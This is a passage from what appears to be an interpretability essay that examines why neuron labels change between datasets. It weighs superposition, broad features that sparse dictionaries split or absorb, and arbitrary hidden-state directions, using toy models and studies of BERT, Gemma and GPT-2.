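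Chance explains less of the BERT result. The average pattern covered 68% of a neuron's top examples. At that rate, a fresh set of ten from the same corpus would contain at least three matching sentences, the minimum to count as a pattern, 99.7% of the time. Even a weak pattern that fits only 30% would reach that minimum 62% of the time. A second sample of Quora questions would therefore show most of the same patterns, so chance is unlikely to explain why a typical Quora pattern is missing from Wikipedia. Perhaps another tenth of the labels could describe patterns that annotators imagined. Most of the change between corpora in BERT must come from the neurons, the corpora, or both.

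## Could the neuron carry several unrelated features?

Some of the first clear examples of neurons with several unrelated meanings came from image networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons. It also describes a neuron that Olah and colleagues presented in 2017, which responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Someone labelling that neuron from wildlife photographs would probably choose "animal faces", and someone using street scenes would choose "cars", so each label would be correct but incomplete.

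### How one neuron comes to serve several features

The usual explanation is superposition. Elhage and colleagues' toy model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then rebuilds it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

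Without the ReLU, the error is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum is the cost of failing to store features, and the second is the cost of interference between features whose directions overlap. In this linear version, storing an extra feature never saves more than the interference costs, so the network stores only as many features as h has numbers.

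The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. Suppose a single number h stores two features, the first as +1 and the second as −1. If only the first is present, at full strength, then h is 1 and the rebuilt values are ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, which is correct. If both are present at full strength, they cancel and the network loses both. When each feature is present half the time, both are present in 25% of inputs. When each is present 10% of the time, that falls to 1%, whereas dropping one feature would cause an error in 10% of inputs. Storing rare features together therefore causes fewer errors than dropping one.

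To see what this does to neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden list, so that h = ReLU(Wx). This gives h a privileged basis. They trained networks with five neurons on ten features of decreasing importance and examined the best of 1,000 training runs for each level of sparsity.

| How often each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features stored |
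|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, each feature activates a pair of neurons. Five neurons make ten pairs, so each neuron responds to four features. Only the other active neuron distinguishes those four features, and someone who labels one neuron at a time doesn't see it.

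Elhage and colleagues warn that it is unclear how much of this applies to real networks. They consider it a significant weakness that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this toy task. But if real networks behave similarly, superposition is a natural explanation for changing labels, because the features that share a neuron are mostly rare, and one dataset is likely to contain rare features that another lacks.

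A neuron can also become polysemantic when the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. A network's weights are random before training, so one neuron will happen to respond to dogs slightly more than the others do. Training strengthens that response, and if training also favours sparse activations, that neuron can become the one that represents dogs. If the same neuron also happened to respond most to aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

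Neurons that carry several unrelated features could be common, even in a network with more neurons than features. With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A network with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons would therefore start with about 50 pairs that share a neuron. In the simplest toy model, about half of these pairs still share a neuron after training.

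However, the surviving pairs in that model don't fit the labelling problem well. One feature raises the neuron's activation and the other lowers it, so only the first can appear in the top examples. A dataset without the first feature would produce top examples with activations near zero, not a clear second label. The model also assumes that no input contains two features at once, so sharing a neuron causes unusually little interference.

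Finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't show which of these processes produced it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that neurons also look polysemantic when the features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. In that case, the neuron is an arbitrary direction, and the network may have enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

### What the top examples of such a neuron look like

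Suppose a neuron in a language model has the activation

a = 1.0 f₁ + 0.9 f₂ + 0.6 f₃,

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the strengths of court citations, baking instructions and train timetables in a sentence, each between 0 and 1. The neuron is invented, but its activation is a weighted sum of features, like that of a neuron in the toy network. Suppose also that there are three corpora: court records, recipes and travel advice. Each contains 1,000 sentences with its own feature, at strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no sentences with the other two.

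The top ten sentences from the court records are all citations, with activations between 0.99 and 1. The top ten from the recipes are all baking instructions, at about 0.9, and the top ten from the travel advice are all timetables, at about 0.6. The top ten from a second sample of each corpus would have the same theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in BERT, where the top examples' activations also differed between corpora.

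Combining the three corpora would hide the problem. This table shows where the 3,000 sentences fall:

| Activation | Court citations | Baking instructions | Train timetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 333 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 600 | 667 | 1,000 |

The first baking instruction is about 101st in the combined ranking, and the first timetable is about 734th. Someone who read only the top 100 would see nothing but court citations. Below 0.6, timetables are the largest group.

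If a neuron is polysemantic in this way, the examples that activate it most strongly should seem to share one feature, even in a mixed corpus, while those that activate it more weakly should seem to involve several unrelated features. A single large corpus is enough to check this, whereas checking whether the label changes requires at least two corpora.

### Evidence from language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect over 100 features of text, such as its language or a particular phrase, and limited how many neurons each classifier could use. In the early layers, they found many features represented by combinations of neurons. The neurons that represented "social security", for example, also responded to many unrelated phrases.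 In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single feature, such as Python code, though they cautioned that their methods could not prove this.

They also describe an ambiguity in most evidence of this kind. A neuron that activates on nearly every case of a feature, but also on many other inputs, could be polysemantic or could represent something more general than the feature being tested. For example, a neuron that activates on every politician's name and many other inputs might respond to politicians and several unrelated things, or it might respond to politics.

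Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, extended the phrase test to 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They measured how often a classifier ranks a text containing the pair above a text containing only one of the two words. On average, classifiers using one neuron did so 85% to 89% of the time, depending on the layer, and classifiers using eight neurons did so 98% to 99% of the time. Yet the top example for the best single neuron almost never contained the pair. For transcoder latents, the top example contained it in 75.6% of cases.

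This suggests that the early layers spread information about a word pair over several neurons, each of which responds more strongly to something else, so a labeller would not find the pair in these neurons' top examples. The figure rose to 20.1% in a Gemma 4 model with about nine times as many neurons per layer. One would expect a rise if neurons carry several features because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, but the two models also differ in other ways. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that a classifier can do well even if the network doesn't represent the pair as a feature.

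A neuron can appear polysemantic because it responds to a word with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) considers neurons that respond to both "financial bank" and "river bank". Such a neuron may just be responding to the word "bank", before the model has worked out which meaning applies. It would then get different labels from business news and from a geography textbook, even though it had only one feature. The paper concludes that shared word forms account for most of what the standard measures count as polysemanticity, and that only a small remainder is genuine superposition. It is less clear that shared words could explain neurons that respond to large collections of different phrases.

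#### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran something close to the single-corpus check described above. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten excerpts that activate one neuron, ten that activate another, and one more that activates one of the two. The model had to identify which neuron the last excerpt activates. This is easy if each neuron's excerpts share a clear theme and hard if they don't. They ran the same test on transcoder latents, with 500 trials for each version.

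When the ten excerpts were those with the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as latents. In the other version, Shabalin and Piotrowski sorted the excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and took one from each. The neurons then did noticeably worse than the latents. The invented neuron would produce the same pattern, because the excerpts that activate it most strongly share a clear theme and the others are a mixture.

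The comparison is not conclusive, because the two ranges may not be comparable. Many latents closely copy a neuron, but the typical copy is active only about a third as often as the neuron. The latent's full range may therefore correspond to only the upper part of the neuron's range. A neuron with one feature could also look worse at lower activations if those were mostly noise.

Like most recent open models, Gemma uses gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the hidden state and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two cases are about equally common and correspond to nearly perpendicular input directions. In effect, each neuron detects one thing with positive activations and another with negative ones, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as two units. A label based on the highest activations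 covers only the positive unit, while sorting activations by absolute value would mix the two. The results above already separate the two units, so mixing them doesn't explain the neurons' poor performance on weaker activations.

#### Groups within one neuron's activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for separate features more directly. They took 50 random neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and collected up to 4,096 strong activations of each. They sorted each neuron's activations into 16 groups by which other neurons were active at the same time. They then showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 examples from two of a neuron's groups and asked which group a new example belonged to. Claude was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

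A second version gave Claude the top examples of the four other neurons most closely associated with each group, instead of examples from the group itself. Claude was still right 76.4% of the time. This result fits the toy model, in which the combination of active neurons identifies the feature.

But groups can be easy to tell apart without being unrelated. The grouping method always returns 16 groups, whatever the neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to pets, one group might be dogs and another cats, and Claude could easily separate them. Running the same test on neurons known to carry only one feature would show how much of the 93.3% to expect even without unrelated features, but Shabalin and Piotrowski don't report such a control.

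Their most detailed example is easier to judge. They asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word "красное" and studied how it arrived at "red". In layer 22, three neurons were active, and none of them was a dedicated "red" neuron:

| Neuron | Activation on the Russian word | What else activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | 8.00 | names of colours, and the word "color" |
| 5039 | 5.31 | "red", "transparent", "visible", "display", "redirect" |
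| 10102 | 1.40 | words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy" |

"Red" is the obvious candidate for something that activates all three. In one transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found two latents whose top examples contained only the word "red". One latent's direction was close to a mixture of 0.68 parts neuron 5039, 0.38 parts neuron 7405 and small amounts of two other neurons. The mixture had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the latent, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone.

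Neuron 5039 is a good candidate for a label that would change with the corpus. Its strong activations formed separate groups for "red", for transparency in the sense of openness and fairness, and for things that are visible or see-through. A researcher might label it "the colour red" from paint catalogues and "openness" from company reports, but nobody has tried this. Some of the groups may also be related. "Transparent", "visible", "display" and "appear" all have to do with what can be seen, and "redirect" begins with the letters of "red", so the neuron may have two features instead of five or six. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the case preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity, and are unsure how far the model itself represents the features that the transcoder found.

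### The test on the scene network

Unlike these studies, Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether polysemantic neurons are the ones whose labels change. They scored each of their 69 relabelled channels on each dataset's pictures for the label it got from the other dataset. Channel 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal, but it scored only 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k and 0.0 for "pool table" on Pascal, well below the threshold of 0.04. Only seven of the 69 channels passed the threshold, two on ADE20k's pictures and five on Pascal's, so they ruled out polysemantic neurons as the cause.

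The test is much too strict to support that conclusion. As the earlier example of a dog detector showed, scores have a ceiling because Bau and colleagues count a channel as active at only 0.5% of picture locations. If a concept covers a share p of the total picture area, its overlap with the active area can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and their combined area can't be smaller than the larger. The highest possible score is therefore

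min(p, 0.005) / max(p, 0.005).

| Share of picture area covered by the concept | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.05% | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.025 |

Even a perfect detector can't exceed 0.04 for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the picture area, or more than 12.5%. (This assumes that the active share is 0.5% in each dataset. Bau and colleagues score each concept only on pictures with labels of the same kind, such as objects or textures, so the exact share may differ.)

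Real detectors score well below these limits. If the dog detector reached a quarter of its limit on each dataset, it would score about 0.10 on Pascal but only 0.025 on ADE20k, so it would fail the test even though it responds to dogs in both.

Differences in vocabulary may explain zeros beyond those of the 18 channels labelled "bus", "airplane" or "train" on Pascal. The seven channels labelled "TV" on Pascal and the two labelled "potted plant" also scored exactly 0.0 on ADE20k, so the ADE20k half of the test may have been impossible to pass for 27 of the 69 channels. The Pascal half has similar gaps. The three channels labelled "field" on ADE20k and the three labelled "seat" all scored 0.0 on Pascal.

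Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a channel with only one feature could pass. The label pairs for the seven channels that passed include "waterfall" and "mountain", "table" and "wine glass", "water" and "boat", and "bed" and "curtain". The two things in each pair often appear side by side. A channel's activation map is much coarser than the picture, so a single active patch can easily cover both a wine glass and part of the table under it.

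A channel that responds to two concepts may also score too low on one of them, because both must share the 0.5% of locations that count as active. If the second concept covers 0.5% of the picture area, it must fill at least 7.7% of the channel's active area to score 0.04. If it covers 5% of the picture area, it must fill at least 42%. A concept that activates the channel slightly less strongly than another may fall far short of that share, for the same reason that baking instructions don't appear among the invented neuron's top examples when the corpora are combined.

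Channel 185 may carry two unrelated features, chairs and horses. It scored 0.077 for "chair" and 0.014 for "horse" on ADE20k, and 0.011 for "chair" and 0.153 for "horse" on Pascal. Chairs are nearly as common in Pascal's pictures as in ADE20k's, so a shortage of chairs doesn't explain why their score fell so far. If the channel responded strongly to horses and less strongly to chairs, the active area on Pascal would include the horses and leave out many of the chairs, and the channel would fail the test because it is polysemantic. But the scores might be similar if it responded to four thin legs, which horses and many chairs have.

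## Could the neuron carry one broad feature that looks different in each dataset?

A neuron that responds to four thin legs carries only one feature, and "chair" and "horse" are both too narrow as labels for it. Many features have varieties like these, and some varieties activate the neuron more strongly than others. Each dataset's top examples come from the variety in it that activates the neuron most strongly, so the label can change even though the feature stays the same.

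### One feature, three different lists

Suppose that, unlike the invented neuron with three unrelated features (court citations, baking instructions and train timetables), a second neuron has only one, formulaic writing. Its activation is a = g, where g measures how closely a sentence follows a set formula. The maximum of g is 1.0 for court citations, which are the most rigid, 0.9 for baking instructions, such as "bake at 180°C for 25 minutes", and 0.6 for train times, which people tend to write in looser sentences. If the values of g in each corpus are spread evenly from 0 to that corpus's maximum, the second neuron has the same set of activations there as the original.

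The two neurons can then have the same top examples and activations in every corpus, so they will get the same three labels. A second sample from each corpus won't distinguish them. Pooling the corpora won't either, because the combined ranking is also the same. The neurons differ only on other text, such as a wedding invitation or a shipping forecast, which would activate the twin but not the neuron with three features.

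The possibility of one broad feature weakens some of the evidence for unrelated features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the weaker activations of Gemma's neurons shared less of a common theme than those of transcoder latents. A neuron that carried one broad feature, such as "formulaic writing", would give the same result, because its weaker examples would look incoherent to anyone who hadn't thought of that feature.

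Real cases can be just as hard to judge. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) ran a sparse autoencoder on text unlike the mostly English web pages whose GPT-2 activations it was trained on. One latent responds to French loan words on the web pages and is active much more widely on French Wikipedia. Its label would probably change from "French loan words" to "French", and a single feature could easily explain both. Another latent responds to islands and beaches on the web pages, but to nested indentation in program code. These have no obvious property in common, though they may still share one.

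### Splitting and absorption

Most of what researchers know about broad features comes from sparse dictionaries, because the latent for a broad feature often changes when the dictionary gets larger.

One such change is feature splitting. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of punctuation. A small dictionary might have one latent for all punctuation marks, while a larger one might have separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they observed it in a small language model. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three did, and in one of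 16,384, many more did.

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops responding to some of the examples it used to cover. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one of them responded to "she", "her", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent still responded to female words except "Lily" and "Sue", which now had latents of their own.

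*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains why this happens. Training penalises a dictionary for having many active latents. For the word "short", an intuitive dictionary would activate two latents, "short" and "starts with S". But the dictionary can activate only the "short" latent if it builds the "starts with S" direction into that latent.

In their toy example, a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Without absorption, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents are active for these two features. With absorption, the average is 0.25 and the reconstruction is just as accurate, so training favours absorption.

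Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in the small language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". Switching off the separate "short" latent made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter of "short". After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, switching it off had little effect.

Splitting makes it harder to tell a broad neuron from a polysemantic one. Suppose a neuron responds to all punctuation. A large dictionary would describe its activation as a sum of contributions from separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks, so the neuron would seem to carry at least three features. Whether that description is wrong depends on whether the narrower latents match anything in the network.

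### Are the narrower latents real features?

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a network has many true features in clusters of similar directions, and that a small dictionary has room for only one latent per cluster. They think a larger dictionary comes closer to the true features. Their best evidence is that narrower latents have different effects on the next word. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower one for "the" in machine-learning text did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". One of the three base64 latents also responded to strings that encode readable text, a distinction the researchers hadn't been looking for.

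Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found something similar without a sparse autoencoder. They split a table of activations A into two smaller ones, A ≈ ZY, to find groups of MLP neurons that are active together. Each column of Z lists the neurons in one group and their weights, and Y contains how strongly each group is active on each token. The groups for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day's group also had some neurons of its own.

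They then amplified these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's score for each day as the next word. Amplifying the core neurons raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered 40 of the 42 scores for other days. Shafran and colleagues conclude that splitting reflects the way the model combines neurons and is not necessarily a byproduct of training a dictionary.

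A core weekday neuron is a good candidate for a broad feature whose label changes with the dataset. Someone might label it "Sunday" from church newsletters and "Friday" from restaurant adverts. But the experiment amplified the core neurons as a group, so it doesn't show what any one of them does alone. The days of the week are also an unusually tidy category, so finding real sub-features there doesn't mean that every latent in a large dictionary is a real sub-feature.

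A larger dictionary can split features simply because doing so lowers its training loss. The loss of a typical sparse autoencoder is its reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. Suppose the dictionary rebuilds an input from two latents at right angles, with activations of 3 and 4, so the penalty is proportional to 7. A single latent pointing in the input's direction could rebuild it equally well with an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A dictionary with spare latents can therefore lower its loss by giving this combination its own latent, whether or not the network treats the combination as a unit. Dorrell shows that a dictionary of unlimited size can reach the lowest possible loss by having a separate latent for every input.

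Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when a broader latent is active. "Dog" and "labrador" therefore can't both keep their natural meanings, even if the network represents both. The dictionary has to divide dogs into narrower categories or leave labradors out of "dog". The proof is about ideal dictionaries, which real autoencoders only approximate. But when Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents of the GPT-2 autoencoder on the kind of text used to train it, no pair violated the mathematical condition behind this result.

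*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an even clearer case from Makelov and colleagues. They considered data with only two true features, where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. They also found that a property with two possible values was spread over at least ten latents in GPT-2 small, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. The survey found no study showing that these latents have different effects on the model.

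Features that vary continuously could cause the same problem. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained dictionaries on points around a circle. As they added latents, up to dozens, the loss kept falling and each latent covered a shorter arc. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. The paper leaves open which case is closer to real networks.

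The training method affects how much a dictionary splits features. Bussmann and colleagues trained a dictionary in nested parts, so that the first 2,048 latents had to do a reasonable job without the others. On a test using the first letters of words, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary. It also needed an average of one latent per letter, while the ordinary dictionary needed three. Both were trained on the same network, so most of the letter splitting in the ordinary dictionary must have come from its training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that nesting builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, so it can't prove that the network has one.

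Both sides are probably partly right. Some features in a network have real sub-features, but dictionaries also split features that have none. We therefore need separate evidence that a narrower latent is a real sub-feature, such as a distinct effect on the output.

A latent can be active only when another is without representing a narrower case of the same concept, so this common test for such pairs is not sufficient. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that is also weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" is. The political latent passes the test as the narrower of the two, although political parties are not a kind of time.

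### Words that follow a neuron across corpora

The BERT study contains more direct evidence about broad features, from a test that doesn't use top examples or labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 915 words and punctuation marks that appear at least 100 times in each of their four corpora. For each neuron, they ranked a corpus's sentences by activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often each word appeared in each group. A word has a steady trend if its count rises at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or falls at every step. If the five counts were in random order, 2 of the 5! = 120 possible orders would be steady trends, or 1.7%.

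| Corpus | Neuron–word pairs with a steady trend | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 27.8% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| QNLI (Wikipedia passages) | 22.7% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Wikipedia | 29.6% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Novels | 27.0% | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of pairs have a steady trend, far more than chance would produce. Only 1.9% have one in all four corpora. That sounds like very little, but it is more than one would expect if a neuron's behaviour in one corpus had nothing to do with its behaviour in another. In that case, the share of pairs rising in all four would be

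0.139 × 0.113 × 0.147 × 0.134 ≈ 0.03%,

and the share falling in all four would be about the same, for a total of about 0.06%. The observed total is about 1.6%, or 25 times as many. The other 0.3% have steady trends in all four corpora, but not all in the same direction.

Some of this excess could arise because common words have less noisy counts, which may make them more likely to show a steady trend in every corpus. But this wouldn't make the trends go in the same direction. If the directions were random, only one in eight of the pairs with four steady trends would have all four going the same way, but about 84% do (1.6 out of 1.9). So some of what BERT's neurons respond to does carry over from one corpus to another.

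But only about 6% of the steady trends on Quora go the same way in all three other corpora. The corpora are probably more alike than this figure suggests, because the test is strict. A word that occurs 100 times in a corpus appears about 20 times in each group, give or take 4, so random variation will often break a gentle but real trend between one group and the next.

Two of the corpora, QNLI and the Wikipedia sample, come from the same source, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how many trends disappear for this reason. The next table is calculated from the study's figures.

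| Second corpus | QNLI trends that recur in the same direction | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47% | 15% |
| Quora | 28% | 14% |
| Novels | 26% | 14% |

Fewer than half of the trends recur even between two sets of Wikipedia text. After correction for chance, trends from QNLI carry over to Quora or the novels about two fifths as often as to other Wikipedia text. So there is some shared meaning, but most of the trends seem to belong to one kind of text.

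The shared meaning may be something annotators don't usually write down. The quotation mark has steady trends on the most neurons (125), followed by "can" (120), "is" (99), "are" (98) and "was" (97). These are mostly matters of grammar, whereas many of the annotators' labels were topics, such as "school districts". A neuron that responded to the past tense could easily get a different topic as its label in every corpus. The neuron could also be tracking sentence length. Longer sentences contain more of most common words, so the counts of many words would rise together.

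The test can also miss broad features because it only detects those that show up in the same words across corpora. If a neuron responded to pets, "dog" might have a steady trend in one corpus and "cat" in another, and neither would count as shared.

### Which concepts count as broad features?

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept by how BERT arranges sentences in the space of its hidden states. A global concept has a direction that leads to it from anywhere in the space. If mathematics is a global concept, moving in its direction from any sentence leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. A dataset-level concept has a direction that leads to it only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. The direction that leads to mathematics among Quora questions might lead to no particular concept among sentences from novels. If mathematics is a local concept,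 sentences about it sit close together but do not become steadily more common in any direction.

Of these, only a global concept counts as a broad feature, because it gives the neuron the same meaning in every dataset. Word trends that agree in all four corpora are evidence of global concepts, while trends confined to one corpus suggest dataset-level concepts. If a neuron has only dataset-level concepts, testing it on more varied text will add labels but won't reveal a meaning they share. We learn even less about the neuron from a local concept, because any direction whose top examples happen to fall in the mathematics cluster would get the label "mathematics".

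A global concept also doesn't fully explain a changing label unless each label is a version of that concept. A neuron could be weakly linked to the past tense in every dataset and still get its labels from something else. Nobody has compared the words that follow a neuron across all four corpora with that neuron's labels.

A changing label doesn't rule out a broad feature. Formulaic writing is a global concept for the invented twin, yet that neuron gets a different label from each corpus. This is a counterexample to Bolukbasi and colleagues' stronger claim that if a direction's meaning changes between datasets, a global concept can't be the source of the patterns in its top examples.

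Neuron 221 might still carry one broad feature. The study prints nine of the neuron's top examples, three each from Quora, QNLI and the novels, and all nine contain the name of a particular person, band or football club. Names are common in this kind of text, so this may well be a coincidence. It would be easy to check whether the neuron's activation rises with the number of names in a sentence, but nobody seems to have done so.

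## Could the neuron be an arbitrary direction with no meaning of its own?

Training may have given the neuron no role of its own, unlike a polysemantic neuron or a neuron with one broad feature, which both represent something. The neuron's axis would then be just one of infinitely many directions along which one could measure the layer's activations.

An arbitrary direction differs from a polysemantic neuron mainly in that it mixes far more features. The invented neuron had weights of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 on its three features and zero on all others. A random direction in a space of d dimensions typically overlaps with any given feature's direction by about 1/√d. In BERT's 768-dimensional hidden state, its weight on each feature would typically be about 0.036 in size, positive for some features and negative for others, so no short list of features could describe it.

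### Why the design singles out some axes

Inside an MLP, the function σ acts on each neuron separately, so the choice of axes affects what the network computes. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, and σ is the ReLU. The output is (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so adjusting the next weights can't undo the rotation here, although it could for the hidden state.

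This is a reason training might line features up with neurons. If f is the strength of a "dog" feature, a neuron that computes ReLU(f − 0.5) outputs zero for faint traces of dog, which may only be noise. If the neuron instead lies halfway between "dog" and a "car" feature of strength g, it computes ReLU((f + g)/√2 − 0.5). A faint trace of dog (f = 0.3) still has no effect on its own. But if the picture also contains a car (g = 1), the same trace raises the activation from 0.21 to 0.42, so the neuron no longer filters it out.

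Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, explain the effect geometrically. With three neurons, the signs of the inputs divide the space into eight regions. The ReLU leaves one region unchanged, reduces one to a single point, flattens three onto planes and maps each of the other three onto a different neuron's axis. In those last three regions, only one neuron is active, so it has to represent every input. This suggests that neurons that are often active alone should be easier to interpret. In an image network, Klindt and colleagues found that neurons that tended to be active together with others were harder to interpret.

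Features don't necessarily line up with neurons, even when they have a reason to. In an early layer of the same kind of network, Klindt and colleagues grouped similar activations into clusters and used each cluster's centre as a direction. Each direction's top images resembled one another more than a single neuron's top images did. However, the same was true in untrained networks, so the result can't be due only to learned features.

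### The axes of the hidden state in practice

No such function acts on the hidden state's coordinates, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that some of the hidden state's axes are unusual. The paper followed up work by Tim Dettmers, who had noticed that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over all the coordinates.

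In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with such outliers. Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. If every feature has a random direction, the coordinates of a hidden state should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same hidden states.

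One possible cause of the outliers was LayerNorm, a step that rescales the hidden state and has a separate multiplier for each coordinate. Replacing it with a version that has one shared multiplier didn't remove them. Another possible cause was rounding error, but rotating a finished model barely changed its performance. Models trained with random rotations built in also did as well as ordinary ones, and the kurtosis of their hidden states was almost exactly 3. A transformer therefore doesn't need special hidden-state axes to work well.

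That left Adam, the rule that most projects use to turn errors into weight changes. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its results depend on the axes in which the weights are written. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but hadn't tested it directly. Caples and Neuhaus tested it in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with a simpler rule that doesn't depend on the axes, although training with the simpler rule took about 16 times as many steps. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that does its averaging in a rotated basis, which effectively eliminates the outliers. *S2D* (2026) concludes from this line of research that the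 extreme values are mostly artifacts of training.

BERT also has outlier coordinates, such as coordinate 381 (*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, 2022). *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few of them significantly disrupts the model, even though this changes less than 0.0001% of its parameters. BERT's reliance on them is consistent with the rotation experiments, because a network can come to depend on a coordinate that it wouldn't have needed if it had been trained differently.

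A few hidden-state coordinates are special, but that is no reason to expect the others to have a meaning. Extreme values don't by themselves show that a coordinate means anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe neuron 221 as behaving like many other coordinates of BERT's hidden state, so it may well be arbitrary.

### How any direction gets coherent top examples

The top examples for an arbitrary direction can share a clear theme, and that theme can differ between datasets. To see why, suppose the hidden states h of a dataset form a roughly Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. The cloud has an average hidden state m and a covariance matrix S, which describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates rise and fall together. For any direction v, a sentence's activation along v is v·h, which has mean v·m and variance v·Sv.

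We want to know what a sentence is like if its activation is some high number t. We can split its hidden state into three parts:

h = m + b(v·h − v·m) + e,

where b is a fixed list of numbers and e is whatever is left over. The covariance between h and the activation is Sv, so if we choose b = Sv/(v·Sv), the leftover e has no correlation with the activation. In a Gaussian cloud, this means that e is independent of the activation and averages zero even among the top examples. Sentences with activation t therefore centre on

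m + Sv (t − v·m)/(v·Sv).

Everything in this formula except v and t comes from the dataset. The top examples differ from the dataset's average sentence, m, along the direction Sv, which depends on how that dataset's sentences vary.

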